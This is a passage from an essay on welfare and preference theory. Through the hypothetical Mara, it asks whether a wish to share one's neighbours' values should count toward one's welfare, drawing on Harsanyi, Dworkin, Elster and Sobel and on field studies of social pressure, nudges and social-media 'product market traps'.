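Suppose Mara still wants to share her neighbours' values after learning the facts and thinking the matter through. A friend who leaves out this wish and judges by diversity alone will rank R, the life apart, above P, the life in which she adopts the town's values. The friend therefore needs a good reason either to count the wish or to leave it out.

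Laundering preferences means leaving them out of a welfare judgement because of their content or origin. Most arguments for it come from people asking how a society should add up its members' preferences, not how well one person's life goes. An envious man may get something he wants when his neighbour's business fails, but a government can still refuse to give his envy any weight. Mara's friend therefore has to ask whether each argument shows that satisfying a want does nothing for Mara, or only that other people needn't help her satisfy it.

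### Malice and envy

Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up a person's wants as a weighted sum, held that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for her. He defends this view in an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). He starts by idealising preferences, much as Arneson does. In his view, social utility, the total that a utilitarian tries to increase, includes only a person's true preferences. These are the ones she would have if she were fully informed and reasoning carefully.

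Harsanyi also excludes true preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Utilitarians help people out of goodwill and sympathy, and in his view no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige them to help that person hurt another. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory general theory of which interests are legitimate would be a major step forward, but he left it for another occasion.

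Mara's wish to conform passes this test, since she can come to care about the boatyard without wanting anyone to suffer. But suppose the town also despises the families on the far side of the harbour. If Mara shared that attitude, she would want those families to leave. Harsanyi's rule removes this hostile want but not her general wish to conform, because she would have been just as glad to share a kind attitude. Her friend could then score P on the remaining concerns. P loses little if the town cares mostly about boats, but if contempt for those families is what unites the town, sharing everything else may not give Mara much of what she hoped for.

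### Preferences about other people's lives

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion in 1977. According to BLTC Research's short online guide *Preference*, he distinguished personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. Dworkin held that people have a right to equal consideration when a society distributes goods and opportunities, and that counting external preferences violates this right by counting some people's interests twice.

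Suppose a town of 100 people must either keep the boatyard or replace it with housing. Forty-five people want the yard, and each would gain 1 unit of welfare if it stayed. Forty want the housing, and each would gain 1.2 units from it. Housing wins by 48 to 45. The other 15 have no view of their own, but each would gain 1 unit if the largest group got its way. If we count their wish, the yard wins by 60 to 48. We have then given the yard's supporters extra weight, beyond their own preferences, because other people want them to succeed.

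Mara's wish may not be external in this sense. She wants to hold certain values herself, and her neighbours' values only determine which ones. Her friend could ask how she would feel if the town adopted her opinions instead, to find out how far her wish is about her neighbours. If that would please her just as much, she wants agreement, which is partly a fact about other people. If she also wants the one family that dislikes boats to start liking them, she has an external preference about that family's values.

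The wish to share a concern also differs from the concern itself. Once Mara loves the yard, she shares her neighbours' love of it, and she would still share it if the town closed the yard and they all grieved. A planner who counts her love of the yard as a reason to keep it open should not count her wish to agree with her neighbours as a further reason, since closing the yard would not frustrate that wish.

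Double counting is a problem only when someone adds up several people's preferences. When Mara's friend judges how well her life would go, nobody else's preferences enter the sum, so nobody's can be counted twice. Dworkin was concerned with what a majority may do to individuals. *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (Dworkin 1981) separates the argument that censorship has bad long-term consequences from the argument that it is wrong even if it would make the community better off. His reasons could justify stopping the town from using its wish for agreement against a dissenter, but they do not show that Mara gains nothing from agreeing.

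Excluding all external preferences would also exclude generous ones. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, the lawyer Michael Winger objected that arguments for a welfare programme, or any form of charity, must depend on external preferences. Dworkin's defenders can answer that a poor family's need for food is a personal preference and already counts. That answer preserves the case for welfare programmes, but it still gives no weight to how much the family's neighbours care.

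The strength of a preference does not settle whether to count it. In an example that Sen and Williams discuss, a man would rather not read a certain book, and wants even more strongly for a certain woman not to read it. They argue that the second desire is not morally more important just because it is stronger, since he may have a right to decide whether he reads the book but has no right to decide whether she does. Similarly, a neighbour's strong wish for Mara to give up her city newspaper can count for less than Mara's mild wish to keep reading it.

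Armstrong faced the same choice when considering how an AI might combine the preferences of all humanity. Adding them up might give a majority too much power over how everyone else lives. One option would be to drop every preference about other people, but this would drop most preferences about culture and society, including the wish that others have basic human rights. It would also drop Mara's wish that other people live by different convictions.

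The other option is to drop only anti-altruistic preferences, such as a wish for others to suffer. People could still want a criminal punished to deter crime or to give a victim redress, but not for the sake of abstract justice. Armstrong suspects that people might agree to this compromise, since they often care more about their own lives than about controlling other people's. But some preferences are hard to classify. A man who wants higher status than his neighbours can only get it if theirs is lower than his, and it is unclear whether that makes his wish anti-altruistic.

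Mara's preference for conformity counts under the milder option. Under the stricter one, whether it counts depends on how someone words it. "I want to love what this town loves" sounds like a preference about Mara, while "I want us to love the same things" sounds like a preference about everybody. If both sentences describe the same wish, a rule that counts only one of them is not based on anything important about the wish.

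### Wants with a suspicious origin

Someone may want a harmless thing for a bad reason. Jon Elster's *The Market and the Forum* (1986) separates the morality of a preference, which depends on its content, from its autonomy, which depends on how the person came to have it. Elster cannot define autonomy positively, so he lists processes that undermine it. People may adapt their wants to what is available, or want things because they can't have them. They may be driven to copy others or to differ from them, or be obsessed with novelty or unreasonably opposed to it.

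Elster calls a desire to be like other people "conformism". He uses "conformity" for cases where a drive to be like other people has caused a desire, whatever that desire is for. Mara's conformity preference is conformism in Elster's sense. He gives an example from the historian Theodore Zeldin, who wrote that French peasants gained prestige by following tradition, so that a non-conformist's son might be expected to become a non-conformist too. The son's desire to be different would then be a product of conformity. Someone might also come to want to be like her neighbours without any such drive, for example by comparing several ways of life and deciding that shared convictions suit her best.

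Elster's objection therefore applies to only some conformity preferences, and a judge needs to know which kind Mara has. His essay in Sen and Williams' collection has tests for one of the suspicious processes, adaptation to what is available, which he names after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. If Mara wants to agree with the town, and knows that she is free to agree or not, then a lack of alternatives has not produced her want. If she also still longs for a theatre in a town that will never build one, that would also suggest that her wants do not generally shrink to fit her circumstances.

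Elster tentatively adds the condition that losing one option should not reverse a person's ranking of the others. When the fox gives up on the grapes, he may come to care less about them, but this should not reverse his preference for raspberries over strawberries. Suppose that Mara prefers Q, the life in which she joins in but keeps some convictions, to P. The only cottage where she could live apart is then sold, which rules out R, and she now prefers P to Q. She learned nothing new about either life from the sale, so she has probably adapted. Becoming indifferent between P and Q would not break the condition. The condition cannot help with someone who was born in the town and never had another option to lose.

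People can also come to like what they have because they have learned about it. Elster distinguishes learning from adaptation by asking whether the preference would survive a change of circumstances, just as a judge might take Mara out of the town to see whether she still prefers P. If farm workers came to prefer the city only by adapting to it, they should lose that preference when they move back to the country.

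Adaptation may be objectionable because it has to stay hidden. *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) argues that Elster is right that adaptation undermines autonomy but does not adequately explain why. On the paper's account, adaptation works by covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of the true explanation of her preference. She has not decided on such a preference for herself. The fox could not go on calling the grapes sour while admitting that he did so only because they were out of reach. If Mara can say, "I grew up lonely, and that's why I want to share what these people care about," and still want it as much as before, her loneliness has influenced her openly.

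Even if Mara's wish fails these tests, satisfying it could still make her life go better in one respect. Elster assumes this in his own main example. He imagines that people in Britain before the Industrial Revolution were content because they wanted little, and that industry raised their desires faster than their incomes. Someone who added up satisfied wants would have to prefer the earlier society. Elster refuses to, because he thinks a large gain in autonomy can outweigh a small loss of welfare. His argument works only if the earlier contentment was a real benefit. By the same reasoning, Mara's friend could decide that P would satisfy Mara more but that she would be less autonomous there.

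### Laundering by the person's own standards

The political theorist Robert Goodin defends laundering preferences against the charge that it is just censorship. Liberals usually count nasty preferences like any others and then rely on individual rights to block the worst results. Goodin objects that this disrespects the victims even if their rights protect them, because it treats the wish to humiliate them as a reason to humiliate them. He would rather exclude such preferences from the start, and he looks for grounds for this in what people themselves want.

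Sometimes a person's choices are poor evidence of her preferences. Some of the students in Asch's experiments gave answers they thought were wrong, but this doesn't show that they wanted to give wrong answers. People may also agree to tolerate one another. If Mara's neighbours would like her to share their religion and she would like them to share her politics, they might all prefer a rule under which neither wish counts. The rule would exclude their wishes to be copied, but it would give Mara no reason to drop her own wish to copy them.

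Goodin also appeals to meta-preferences, some of which are only implicit in what a person wants. He takes an example from Elster and Hegel, in which a master wants recognition from a slave he treats as a thing. The master can't get it, just as a country gains nothing from diplomatic recognition by its own colony. To enjoy being looked up to, he needs the slave to be someone whose opinion matters.

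A similar argument applies to Mara. If she wants to share her neighbours' values, she seems committed to wanting at least some of them to hold those values for their own reasons. This may be a reason not to encourage the same wish in everybody, but it is not a reason to stop counting her wish towards her welfare.

Goodin believes that people already launder their own preferences when they decide things together. Anthropologists asked Thai villagers how they intended to vote on public works. Many voted differently after the village meetings, where they had come to care more about the good of the community. Goodin takes this as a sign that public discussion brings out people's public-spirited preferences. But a villager who stops asking for a road past his own house may only be conforming to his neighbours' views. Elster warns that even sincere unanimity can come from conformity rather than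 conviction, so anyone assessing it has to ask how people reached it.

### Reasons to count the wish

The simplest reason to count Mara's wish is that belonging is good for people. She would have company, help when she was ill, and work to do with others. But Q would give her much of this too, so the value of belonging supports P over Q only if sharing convictions adds something more. For some people it does. A man who sings in a church choir without believing may have plenty of friends there and still wish he shared their faith.

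Another reason is that a social origin alone can't disqualify a want. *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour* (von Weizsäcker, 2012) starts from the finding that people's social surroundings and past consumption influence what they prefer. A judge who ignored every want that other people had helped to cause would have to ignore Mara's taste in food, her preference for her native language and probably her love of diversity, which she may have picked up from her friends in the city. A judge can reasonably object to particular kinds of influence, such as threats or deception, but not to influence as such.

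A judge who discards one of Mara's wishes may also be replacing her values with his own. If he admires independence, he will easily see her wish to agree as a weakness and her wish to be different as a sign of character. Elster's list doesn't justify treating the two wishes differently, because it includes both the drive to copy others and the drive to differ from them. A judge who asks where one wish came from should ask the same about the other.

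Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, makes a related complaint about economists. They usually say that they derive social welfare from people's own preferences, but he argues that in practice they assume everyone has much the same preferences and cares only about their own outcomes. In a well-known theory of income tax, for instance, people have identical preferences over consumption and leisure and differ only in their ability to earn. An economist using it could not record that Mara cares what her neighbours value. Manski adds that economists sometimes choose a measure of welfare because it justifies policies they already favour.

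He would count three other kinds of preference. People may care how outcomes are distributed among others. They may value certain actions, their own or other people's, apart from the results. They may also have preferences about how a society should combine its members' preferences. Mara's wish to share her neighbours' values fits none of these exactly, but the reason for counting them also applies to it. If a measure of welfare is supposed to rest on what people want, an economist should not leave out a want because it complicates the model.

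Counting more kinds of preference makes Harsanyi's problem worse, though, because some people's preferences about others are hostile. Manski does not recommend any particular measure of welfare, so an economist who follows him would still have to decide whether to count the wishes of a town in which most people want a minority to be poorer.

Counting everything a person cares about as part of her welfare also raises the problem of Parfit's stranger again. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, asks whether you would rather save 10,000 acres of rainforest or get an important boost to your career. If whatever you prefer on balance is best for you, you can never knowingly sacrifice your good for the forest. But if your welfare includes only some of what you care about, it is no longer obvious why other people should promote your welfare and ignore the other things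 you care about.

Sobel's solution is to let each informed person decide which of her concerns others should count on her behalf, provided she understands how they will add her concerns to everyone else's. Mara could then tell the town's planners to count her wish for a quiet street but not her wish to agree with the majority, because counting that wish would only give the majority more weight. She could also ask her friend, who is advising her about her own life, to count both. This lets her avoid double counting without anyone having to declare her wish worthless. It doesn't tell the friend how much of what Mara chooses is welfare in the narrow sense, but Mara may not mind, since she mainly wants to know how to live.

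### Valuing what others value

A judge who decides to count a conformity preference still has to find out what it is a preference for, and this is difficult when the people Mara wants to follow also want to follow her. Suppose the town is considering a harbour festival. Mara privately values it at 10 and her friend Ines at 0, on a scale they share. Each gives a weight of *c* to the other's final valuation and 1 − *c* to her own private one:

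Mara's final value = (1 − *c*) × 10 + *c* × Ines's final value

Ines's final value = (1 − *c*) × 0 + *c* × Mara's final value

Each valuation depends on the other, but if *c* is less than 1, only one pair of numbers fits both equations. Mara's final value is 10/(1 + *c*), and Ines's is *c* times that.

| Weight on the other's value (*c*) | Mara's final value | Ines's final value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
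| 0.5 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| 1 | any number | the same number |

The more they conform, the closer they get to each other. When *c* reaches 1, their private values drop out of the equations, and any two equal numbers are a solution. They could both love the festival or both detest it, and each would have what she wanted. A judge can't discover which outcome they prefer by studying them more closely, because they no longer prefer either one.

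The final value then depends entirely on who adjusts first, which is an extreme form of path dependence. If Ines adjusts to Mara first, both end up at 10, and if Mara adjusts first, both end up at 0. If they adjust at the same time, Mara goes to 0 and Ines to 10, and they keep swapping forever.

Abram Demski, who writes about decision theory, describes a similar case, in which two lovers care only about each other's satisfaction. Demski considers avoiding the circle by having each person respond only to what the other wants privately. This method would always give an answer, but it would not suit people who want to agree. With *c* at 0.5, Mara and Ines would both value the festival at 5, but with *c* at 0.9, Mara would value it at 1 and Ines at 9, and with *c* at 1 they would have exchanged opinions. One of Demski's readers also objected that caring about someone normally includes caring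 about the people she cares about, which this method ignores.

When both women give each other the same weight, below 1, their final values add up to 10, the same as their private values, so counting their conformity doesn't change the festival's total value. But if Mara gives Ines's view a weight of only 0.1, while Ines gives Mara's a weight of 0.9, Mara values the festival at 9.89 and Ines at 8.90, a total of 18.79. If the weights are swapped, the total is 1.21. A festival that cost 12 on the same scale would be worth holding in the first case but not in the second, even though neither woman's private value has changed.

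Dworkin's worry about double counting is a serious one here. When Ines is the conformist, a planner who adds up final values counts Mara's enthusiasm almost twice and largely ignores Ines's own indifference. The planner could avoid this by using Ines's and Mara's private values to decide whether the festival is worth its cost, and treating their wish to agree as a separate matter. Ines may be glad to share Mara's excitement, but her wish to agree would also be met if they were both bored.

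### When one follows and the other flees

Ines might want to differ from Mara instead. Suppose the festival has a boat race and a concert at the same time, and each woman must go to one of them. Mara wants to go to the same event as Ines, but Ines wants them to go to different ones. Whatever they choose, one of them will be disappointed, and learning more about boats or music won't change that. Over several years they could take turns, so that each got her way half the time.

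One of Demski's readers raised a more general version of this problem by imagining a "consensus spoiler", who wants the opposite of whatever other people want. Economists usually agree that a change is good if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. No change can meet this standard if the group includes the spoiler, because anything that pleased the others would displease him. Demski suggested calling him a contrarian monster, and pointed out that he could have this effect by opposing just one member of the group. A group trying to agree on a plan would have no reason to include him, and Demski thought it would be enough to give his preferences no weight.

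It would be unfair to treat Ines the same way. The spoiler wants other people to be frustrated, which makes him much like the malicious people Harsanyi excludes. Ines only wants an evening of her own, and would be delighted if Mara enjoyed the other event. She frustrates Mara only because Mara wants to follow her. A judge could end the conflict by leaving out either woman's wish, but neither wish is malicious, and nothing about the conflict shows which to leave out. He can count both and accept that the women cannot both get what they want.

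Ines and the spoiler both have preferences that depend on what somebody else chooses. Demski considered defining the contrarian as someone who hates whatever the group decides, and the reader replied that this was slightly circular, since nobody could say what the contrarian wanted until the group had decided. A judge has the same difficulty with a town where everyone wants to value what the others value. He has to look for neighbours who would care about the boats, or the festival, even if nobody else did. If he finds them, Mara has something definite to share. If he doesn't, he can count the pleasure she takes in agreeing, but he can't use it to decide what the town should agree on.

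### The question to put to each wish

The judge can then ask Mara about each thing she wants to share with the town. If she knew how she came to want it, and could disagree without losing anything except the agreement itself, would she still want it to count towards how well her life goes?

The person needs to know where her wish to conform came from, because a wish produced by covert influence may not survive that knowledge. Imagining that she could disagree safely removes the fear of losing friends or work, which might otherwise pass for a love of agreement. The judge asks about the person's own life because, as Sobel's rainforest example shows, she may care about something without wanting anyone to treat it as a benefit to her.

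Mara doesn't have to give the same answer about everything the town values. She might say yes about the boats, because she likes caring about something with other people and knows she came to the town partly for that. But she might say no about the town's contempt for the families across the harbour, once she notices that she began to share it the week her neighbours first invited her to dinner.

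## Measuring what social pressure costs or gives people

Suppose volunteers go door to door in Mara's town every spring to collect for the boatyard, and Mara gives $10. She may have been glad of the chance, or she may have paid to escape an awkward moment on her doorstep. The collection made her life slightly better in the first case and slightly worse in the second, but the gift is the same in both. We therefore can't tell from the gift alone how much the town's pressure harms her or how much its company benefits her.

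Economists often use willingness to pay, the most that a person would pay to have something. The amount is negative if she would pay to avoid it. This puts motives as different as guilt and pride on one scale. To treat the amounts as welfare, economists must assume that what people would pay for something matches how much better off it makes them. To treat them as evidence of idealised preferences, they must also assume that people would give similar answers after learning more and thinking longer. Adding up dollars also gives rich people more influence on the total, because they can afford to pay more.

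### Hiding from the collector

DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, ran a collection of this kind in wealthy towns around Chicago. Their collectors visited 7,668 households on behalf of either a well-known local children's hospital or an out-of-state hurricane research centre that few residents knew. Some households had no warning, while others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before that gave the hour of the visit. Some flyers also had a box to tick if the household did not want to be disturbed.

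If people are warned that a fundraiser will come to their door, those who enjoy giving will probably make sure they are at home, or send a cheque if they can't be. Those who give only because they hate saying no will probably go out or ignore the bell, and they have no reason to send a cheque.

Without a warning, 41% of households opened the door, compared with about 37% with the plain flyer and 32% with the box. The plain flyer did not change how many households gave, perhaps because keen givers who stayed in made up for reluctant ones who hid. The box reduced the number of givers by 28% for the hospital and 40% for the research centre, and nearly all the missing gifts were of $10 or less. Only one household in the whole experiment gave by post or online, which counts against the idea that people wanted to give but disliked talking to strangers.

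To measure in dollars how much people dislike refusing, DellaVigna and colleagues asked another 11,900 households in the same area to complete a survey, varied the payment from nothing to $10, and recorded how many more people opened the door when the pay was higher. They estimated that each dollar a household expects to gain or lose from a visit raises or lowers its chance of opening the door by four percentage points. In their model, the discomfort of refusing the hospital's collector is equivalent to losing $3.75. A household that notices the flyer and doesn't plan to give therefore cuts its chance of opening the door by 15 points, from 41% to 26%. Only about a third of households noticed and remembered the flyer, so the average fall was much smaller.

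In the model, social pressure can also distort a willing person's gift. The discomfort is greatest for someone who gives nothing and falls steadily to zero at $10, the median gift. Each dollar given to the hospital removes 37.5 cents of discomfort. Someone who would happily have given $2 without pressure may give $5 instead, and still feel $1.88 worth of discomfort.

About three quarters of the hospital's donors would have given something without any pressure, but only about half were glad of the visit. Visits for the hospital lowered welfare by an average of $1.10 per household contacted, and visits for the research centre lowered it by $0.44. The better-liked charity did more harm because people found it harder to refuse. After wages, the hospital's collectors raised only 24 cents per household, so each dollar raised would have to produce about $4.50 of benefit to make up for the loss.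 The tick box reduced the loss to 56 cents and, according to the model, would slightly increase the money raised after wages, partly because collectors could skip some doors.

These amounts depend on how the researchers assume generosity varies between people. Under other assumptions, the cost of refusing the hospital ranges from $2.42 to $5.00, but the average effect of a visit is always negative.

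The experiment finds that a gift often doesn't show that the giver is better off. But the researchers assume that people correctly foresee how they will respond at the door. Someone might dread the visit when she reads the flyer and be glad afterwards that she gave. DellaVigna and colleagues acknowledge that in such a case they have measured her welfare as of when she read the flyer. They did not ask people to reflect on their choices, so they can't say which attitude she would keep if she did.

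Mara's friend could still use the idea by checking whether Mara goes out whenever she knows the boatyard's collectors are coming. If Mara does, her gifts probably reflect normative influence. If Mara has a conformity preference, she should want to be at home, because the collection is a chance to join in.

### A letter about the neighbours

Home Energy Reports are letters that tell a household how its energy use compares with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save. Utilities usually judge the reports by their cost and the energy they save. In *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, Allcott and Kessler (2019) asked whether the reports also make recipients better off.

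Energy savings can't tell us whether social pressure helps or harms people, because guilt and pride can produce the same savings with opposite effects on welfare. Suppose a household uses 100 units of gas, and a letter makes it feel 10 cents' worth of guilt for each unit it burns. It cuts back to 95 units. It loses about 25 cents because it valued the five units at slightly more than their price, and it still feels $9.50 worth of guilt about the rest. A tax of 10 cents per unit would have led to the same cut, but the government would have $9.50 to spend. Now suppose the letter instead makes the household feel 10 cents' worth of pride for each unit it saves. It again cuts back to 95, but it gains 50 cents' worth of pride and ends up about 25 cents better off.

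Allcott and Kessler therefore asked people to put a price on the letters. They worked with a gas company in upstate New York and 19,929 households, half of which received up to four letters during one winter. According to the 2016 version of their paper, they then offered recipients a series of choices by post and phone. A household that preferred four more letters plus a $9 cheque to a $10 cheque valued the letters at $1 or more. One that preferred a $9 cheque to four more letters plus a $10 cheque would pay at least $1 to avoid them. They carried out one randomly drawn choice for each household, so people had a reason to answer honestly. About a quarter of the recipients answered.

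Households would pay an average of about $2.80 for another winter of letters, according to *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. A fifth would pay at least $9, while 34% did not want the letters even for free. More than half of that 34% were within a dollar of not caring either way.

The $2.80 is a price for the whole letter, including the tips. To learn about the comparison itself, the researchers reminded a random group of households that the letters compared them with their neighbours. This group would pay 69 cents less than the others, although a gap that large would appear by chance about 8% of the time if the reminder had no effect. But in the phone survey, 49% said they would like the letters less without the comparison, and only 11% said they would like them more. Perhaps many people enjoy the comparison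 or find it useful, even if it makes some uncomfortable. Heavy users of gas were more likely to feel pressured or guilty, and less likely to feel inspired or proud.

Some people's valuations of the letters must have reflected something other than saving gas. In the phone survey, 39% of those who answered the question thought that more letters would not help them use even slightly less gas. Yet the amounts they would pay varied as widely as everyone else's, from strongly negative to strongly positive.

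J-PAL reports that achieving their savings cost households about $2.10 each in money, time, comfort and psychological costs. The letters still produced a net gain of 77 cents per household, but an evaluation that ignored these costs would have put the gain almost four times as high. Allcott and Kessler estimate that ignoring them across all such programmes might overstate the gains by $620 million.

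They assume that willingness to pay equals welfare. To make this more plausible, they waited to ask until people had received the letters for a winter and knew what they were buying. They also checked the answers for consistency. Among 224 households that gave usable answers both by post and by phone, average willingness to pay was almost the same in both, though different members of the household may have replied.

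However, a household can give the same mistaken answer twice. Allcott and Kessler found some evidence that people overestimated how much energy the letters saved, which would make them willing to pay too much. The researchers could have run a small test of whether better information changed the valuations by correcting this mistake and asking again, but they did not.

### The price of being seen

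Whether people want others to see their behaviour may depend on how well they have done. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2022) measured this by asking what people would pay to have different levels of their behaviour made public.

Suppose a gym plans to publish its members' attendance. Before the month begins, a member says how much she would pay to publicise or hide each number of visits she might make. She would pay $4 to hide a month with no visits, nothing to hide or publicise five visits, and $2 to publicise ten. Each payment would change only who knows about a given number of visits, so the amounts separate pride and shame from the benefits of exercise. They also show how she would feel about levels of attendance she may never have.

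Butera and colleagues used this approach in experiments on exercise and charitable behaviour. They ran the exercise experiment with the YMCA (Morrison, 2023, *Essays on Field Experiments in Behavioral Economics*). They also ran an effort task with students in a classroom, people in a laboratory and people online. Public recognition motivated people in every experiment, but its effects on their welfare were very unequal, with significant gains for people who performed well and significant losses for people who performed badly. Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reran the analysis of the effort task, reproduced the results and found only two minor problems.

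Whether publicity is good for a group overall depends on how quickly shame and pride grow. If three gym members with the valuations in the example make zero, five and ten visits, their total is −$4 + $0 + $2 = −$2. Publicity would make them feel worse on balance, though it might improve their health. If the member with no visits would pay only $2 to hide that fact, the total would be zero.

A member's valuation may also depend on what the others do. If people judge her against the average, her five visits will look worse once everyone else makes eight, and she might pay to hide an attendance record she was happy to publish a month earlier. An economist who used her old valuation to predict the effect of a permanent scheme would miss this change. Butera and colleagues therefore estimated models of social signalling, in which, as in Bernheim's model of conformity, people care what others infer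 from their actions.

Their method tests whether people care about publicity for its own sake, but it can measure welfare only if those people can predict how pride and shame will feel. People can also state a price without reflecting on why they care what their neighbours think of their attendance. Someone who decided on reflection that her neighbours' opinion didn't matter might no longer pay anything to hide a month of poor attendance.

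### Leaving alone and leaving together

The usual way to value a product is to ask how much a person would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else goes on using it. This can give a misleading answer if she uses it partly because she doesn't want to be left out. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied this problem by asking college students about TikTok and Instagram, with real money at stake. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) gives the average values for four weeks of TikTok:

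1. With their current network still on TikTok, students valued access at $55.
2. With a smaller network, they valued it at $39.
3. When the choice was whether the whole campus should leave, current users would pay $24 to make this happen. Including students who did not use TikTok, the average rose to $43.

On average, the same group of users wanted $55 to leave TikTok by themselves, but would pay $24 for everyone to leave together. To see how both answers can be reasonable, we can treat the averages as one student's answers and assume that the smaller network is what remains after the rest of the campus leaves. If we value a campus without TikTok at zero, we can work out the other values.

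| | Others use TikTok | Others have left |
|---|---|---|
| She uses TikTok | −$24 | $39 |
| She has left | −$79 | $0 |

A student is better off using TikTok whatever the others do. Using it leaves her at −$24 instead of −$79 if they use it, and at $39 instead of zero if they have left. If every student reasons this way, they all use it and each ends up at −$24, although each would be at zero if they all left.

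The $55 correctly measures what she would lose by quitting TikTok on her own. It is misleading as a measure of the benefit she gets from TikTok's existence, because most of that loss comes from other people using it. Bursztyn and colleagues call such a case a product market trap. DellaVigna and colleagues sent flyers for a similar reason. Once the collector is on the doorstep, giving $5 may be a household's best option, but the household may still wish that nobody had called.

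The evidence for a trap is that users would pay for everyone to stop. The fall from $55 to $39 would not be enough to show one, because any product that people use to communicate becomes less useful when some of them leave. Students who did not use TikTok would pay even more than users on average, since including them raised the amount from $24 to $43. Bursztyn and colleagues think fear of missing out plays an important role in this harm to nonusers. In an early version of the paper, they suggest that luxury brands may have a similar effect, because not owning one can mark a person as low status.

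Users also disagreed with each other, which the averages don't show. Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a blog post about the 2024 version of the study, reports that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were worse off because of the platform. Many of the other students would therefore lose something they valued if the whole campus left.

### Asking about a whole town

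Mara's friend can use the same pair of questions for customs in the town. Suppose Mara goes to a harbour supper every Friday, and would want $50 to stay at home while everyone else went. The friend should also ask how much she would want, or pay, if the town gave up the suppers altogether. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives the cost to her of being the only one absent:

cost of being left out = loss from leaving alone − loss if everyone leaves

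If she would have to be paid $20 to accept the suppers ending, she values the suppers themselves at $20, and the other $30 of her $50 is compensation for being left out. If she would instead pay $10 to end them, being left out would cost her $60, and she is in the same position as the average TikTok user.

If Mara wouldn't mind whether all her neighbours went or all stayed at home, the whole $50 comes from not wanting to be the odd one out. Someone with a conformity preference might answer this way, since she would be doing what her neighbours did in either case. But someone who went only to win their approval might give the same answer. To tell the two apart, the friend would need to ask whether Mara would still want to join in if nobody could find out.

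Asking about the whole group can introduce other motives. A student might pay for everyone on campus to leave TikTok because she disapproves of how other students spend their evenings. That is an external preference, and a judge may have grounds for excluding it from a measure of her own welfare. An experimenter could check for this motive by asking what she would pay for the others to leave while she stayed, and why.

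Bursztyn and colleagues test whether a person's willingness to pay for her own access measures what a product does for her, and they show that it can have the wrong sign. They still assume that her answer about the whole campus measures her welfare correctly. Students know life with TikTok, but most have probably never spent a month on a campus without it. They might miss it more than they expect, or another app might soon take its place. Allcott and Kessler could ask people about letters they had already received. A comparable test would have a campus leave TikTok for a month and then ask the students again.

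Researchers could also ask the students to reconsider their answers, as in the experiments on gambles, but they would have to explain the choices carefully. A student might ask for $55 to leave TikTok while her friends stay, and offer $24 to have them leave with her. These answers are consistent, but she might think they contradict each other and change one to match the other. That would remove the evidence that she was in a trap.

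## When one person wants both to conform and to have diversity

Mara may want to become more like her neighbours but be sorry if everyone in the town did the same. Similarly, a student may stay on TikTok but be willing to pay for the whole campus to leave it.

Her friend has to find out exactly what she would be sorry about. Mara may want to be distinct, which concerns her own position among other people. Or she may hold a diversity value, meaning she values a world in which people hold different values and live in different ways. To tell these apart, she can imagine two towns. In the first, everybody is alike except her. In the second, people differ a great deal and she happens to be typical. If she wants to be distinct, she should prefer the first town, and she might even like her neighbours to be dull, since she could then stand out with less effort. If she holds a diversity value, she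 should prefer the second.

### Standing out within a group

The psychologist Marilynn Brewer (1991) argues in *The Social Self* that people have opposing needs to be like others and to differ from them. In her account, people reconcile these needs through their social identities, the parts of their self-image that come from belonging to groups, and they identify most strongly with groups of intermediate size. Zuckerman (2016) notes that a group of one can't satisfy the need for inclusion, while a group that approaches a majority can't satisfy the need to be different. If Mara's town has 1,000 people, she may feel more attached to the 40 who restore boats with her at weekends than to the town as a whole.

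This theory is called optimal distinctiveness. The online notes *Optimal Distinctiveness Theory* quote the theory's claim that how distinctive an identity is depends on the context. Coming from the town sets Mara apart when she visits the city, but not at the harbour. People can also stand out inside a group they have joined. *Hipsters and the Cool* cites a study by Chan, Berger and van Boven, which found that people pursue both goals at once and aim to be "identifiable, but not identical".

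If Mara wants to be distinct, she may therefore have less of a conflict than she thinks, because she could share the convictions of a small group and differ from everyone outside it. But this would not be enough if she values diversity itself. Brewer's research summary on Grantome, a database of grants, attributes the search for identity to people's need for a stable idea of themselves. Two groups, each made up of identical people, could meet that need, but the town would then contain only two ways of life.

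### When everybody wants to stand out

A population of people who want to be distinct can even end up with no diversity at all. Smaldino and Epstein (2015), in *Social conformity despite individual preferences for distinctiveness*, show how this could happen in a mathematical model. Each person has a position on a line, such as a political opinion or a style of dress. Her ideal position is

average position + δ × standard deviation,

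where the standard deviation measures how spread out people are, and δ is how far from the average she wants to be. The formula uses the standard deviation because the same clothes stand out more in some places than in others. A dark grey suit may turn heads in an office full of black suits, but nobody would notice it in Times Square.

In each round, everyone moves a fixed fraction of the way towards their ideal. Suppose they all want to be one standard deviation above the average, and move 10% of the way each time. They are all moving towards the same point, so the gaps between them shrink by 10% a round. After 50 rounds, the spread is about 0.5% of its original size. Everyone still wants to be distinct, but as people become more alike, a smaller difference satisfies them.

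People also converge if they want to stand out by different amounts and in different directions, as long as these wants don't vary too much. If they vary more, people move apart without limit. To get a stable mixture, Smaldino and Epstein added a small fixed distance to the formula, so that people who wanted to stand out would still do so when everybody else was the same. Diversity then lasted if people had different values of δ. If they all had the same δ, they still bunched together, but the whole bunch kept moving, like a fashion.

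Smaldino and Epstein's model shows what could happen, but they did not test it on data. The people in the model care only about their position relative to others. Someone who loves boats for their own sake wouldn't change her position just because too many others had come to share it. Still, the result shows that a friend can't assume Mara's wish to stand out contributes to diversity without looking at what other people want.

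### Reasons to want people to differ

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic case for letting people live differently, but not all of its arguments support valuing diversity.

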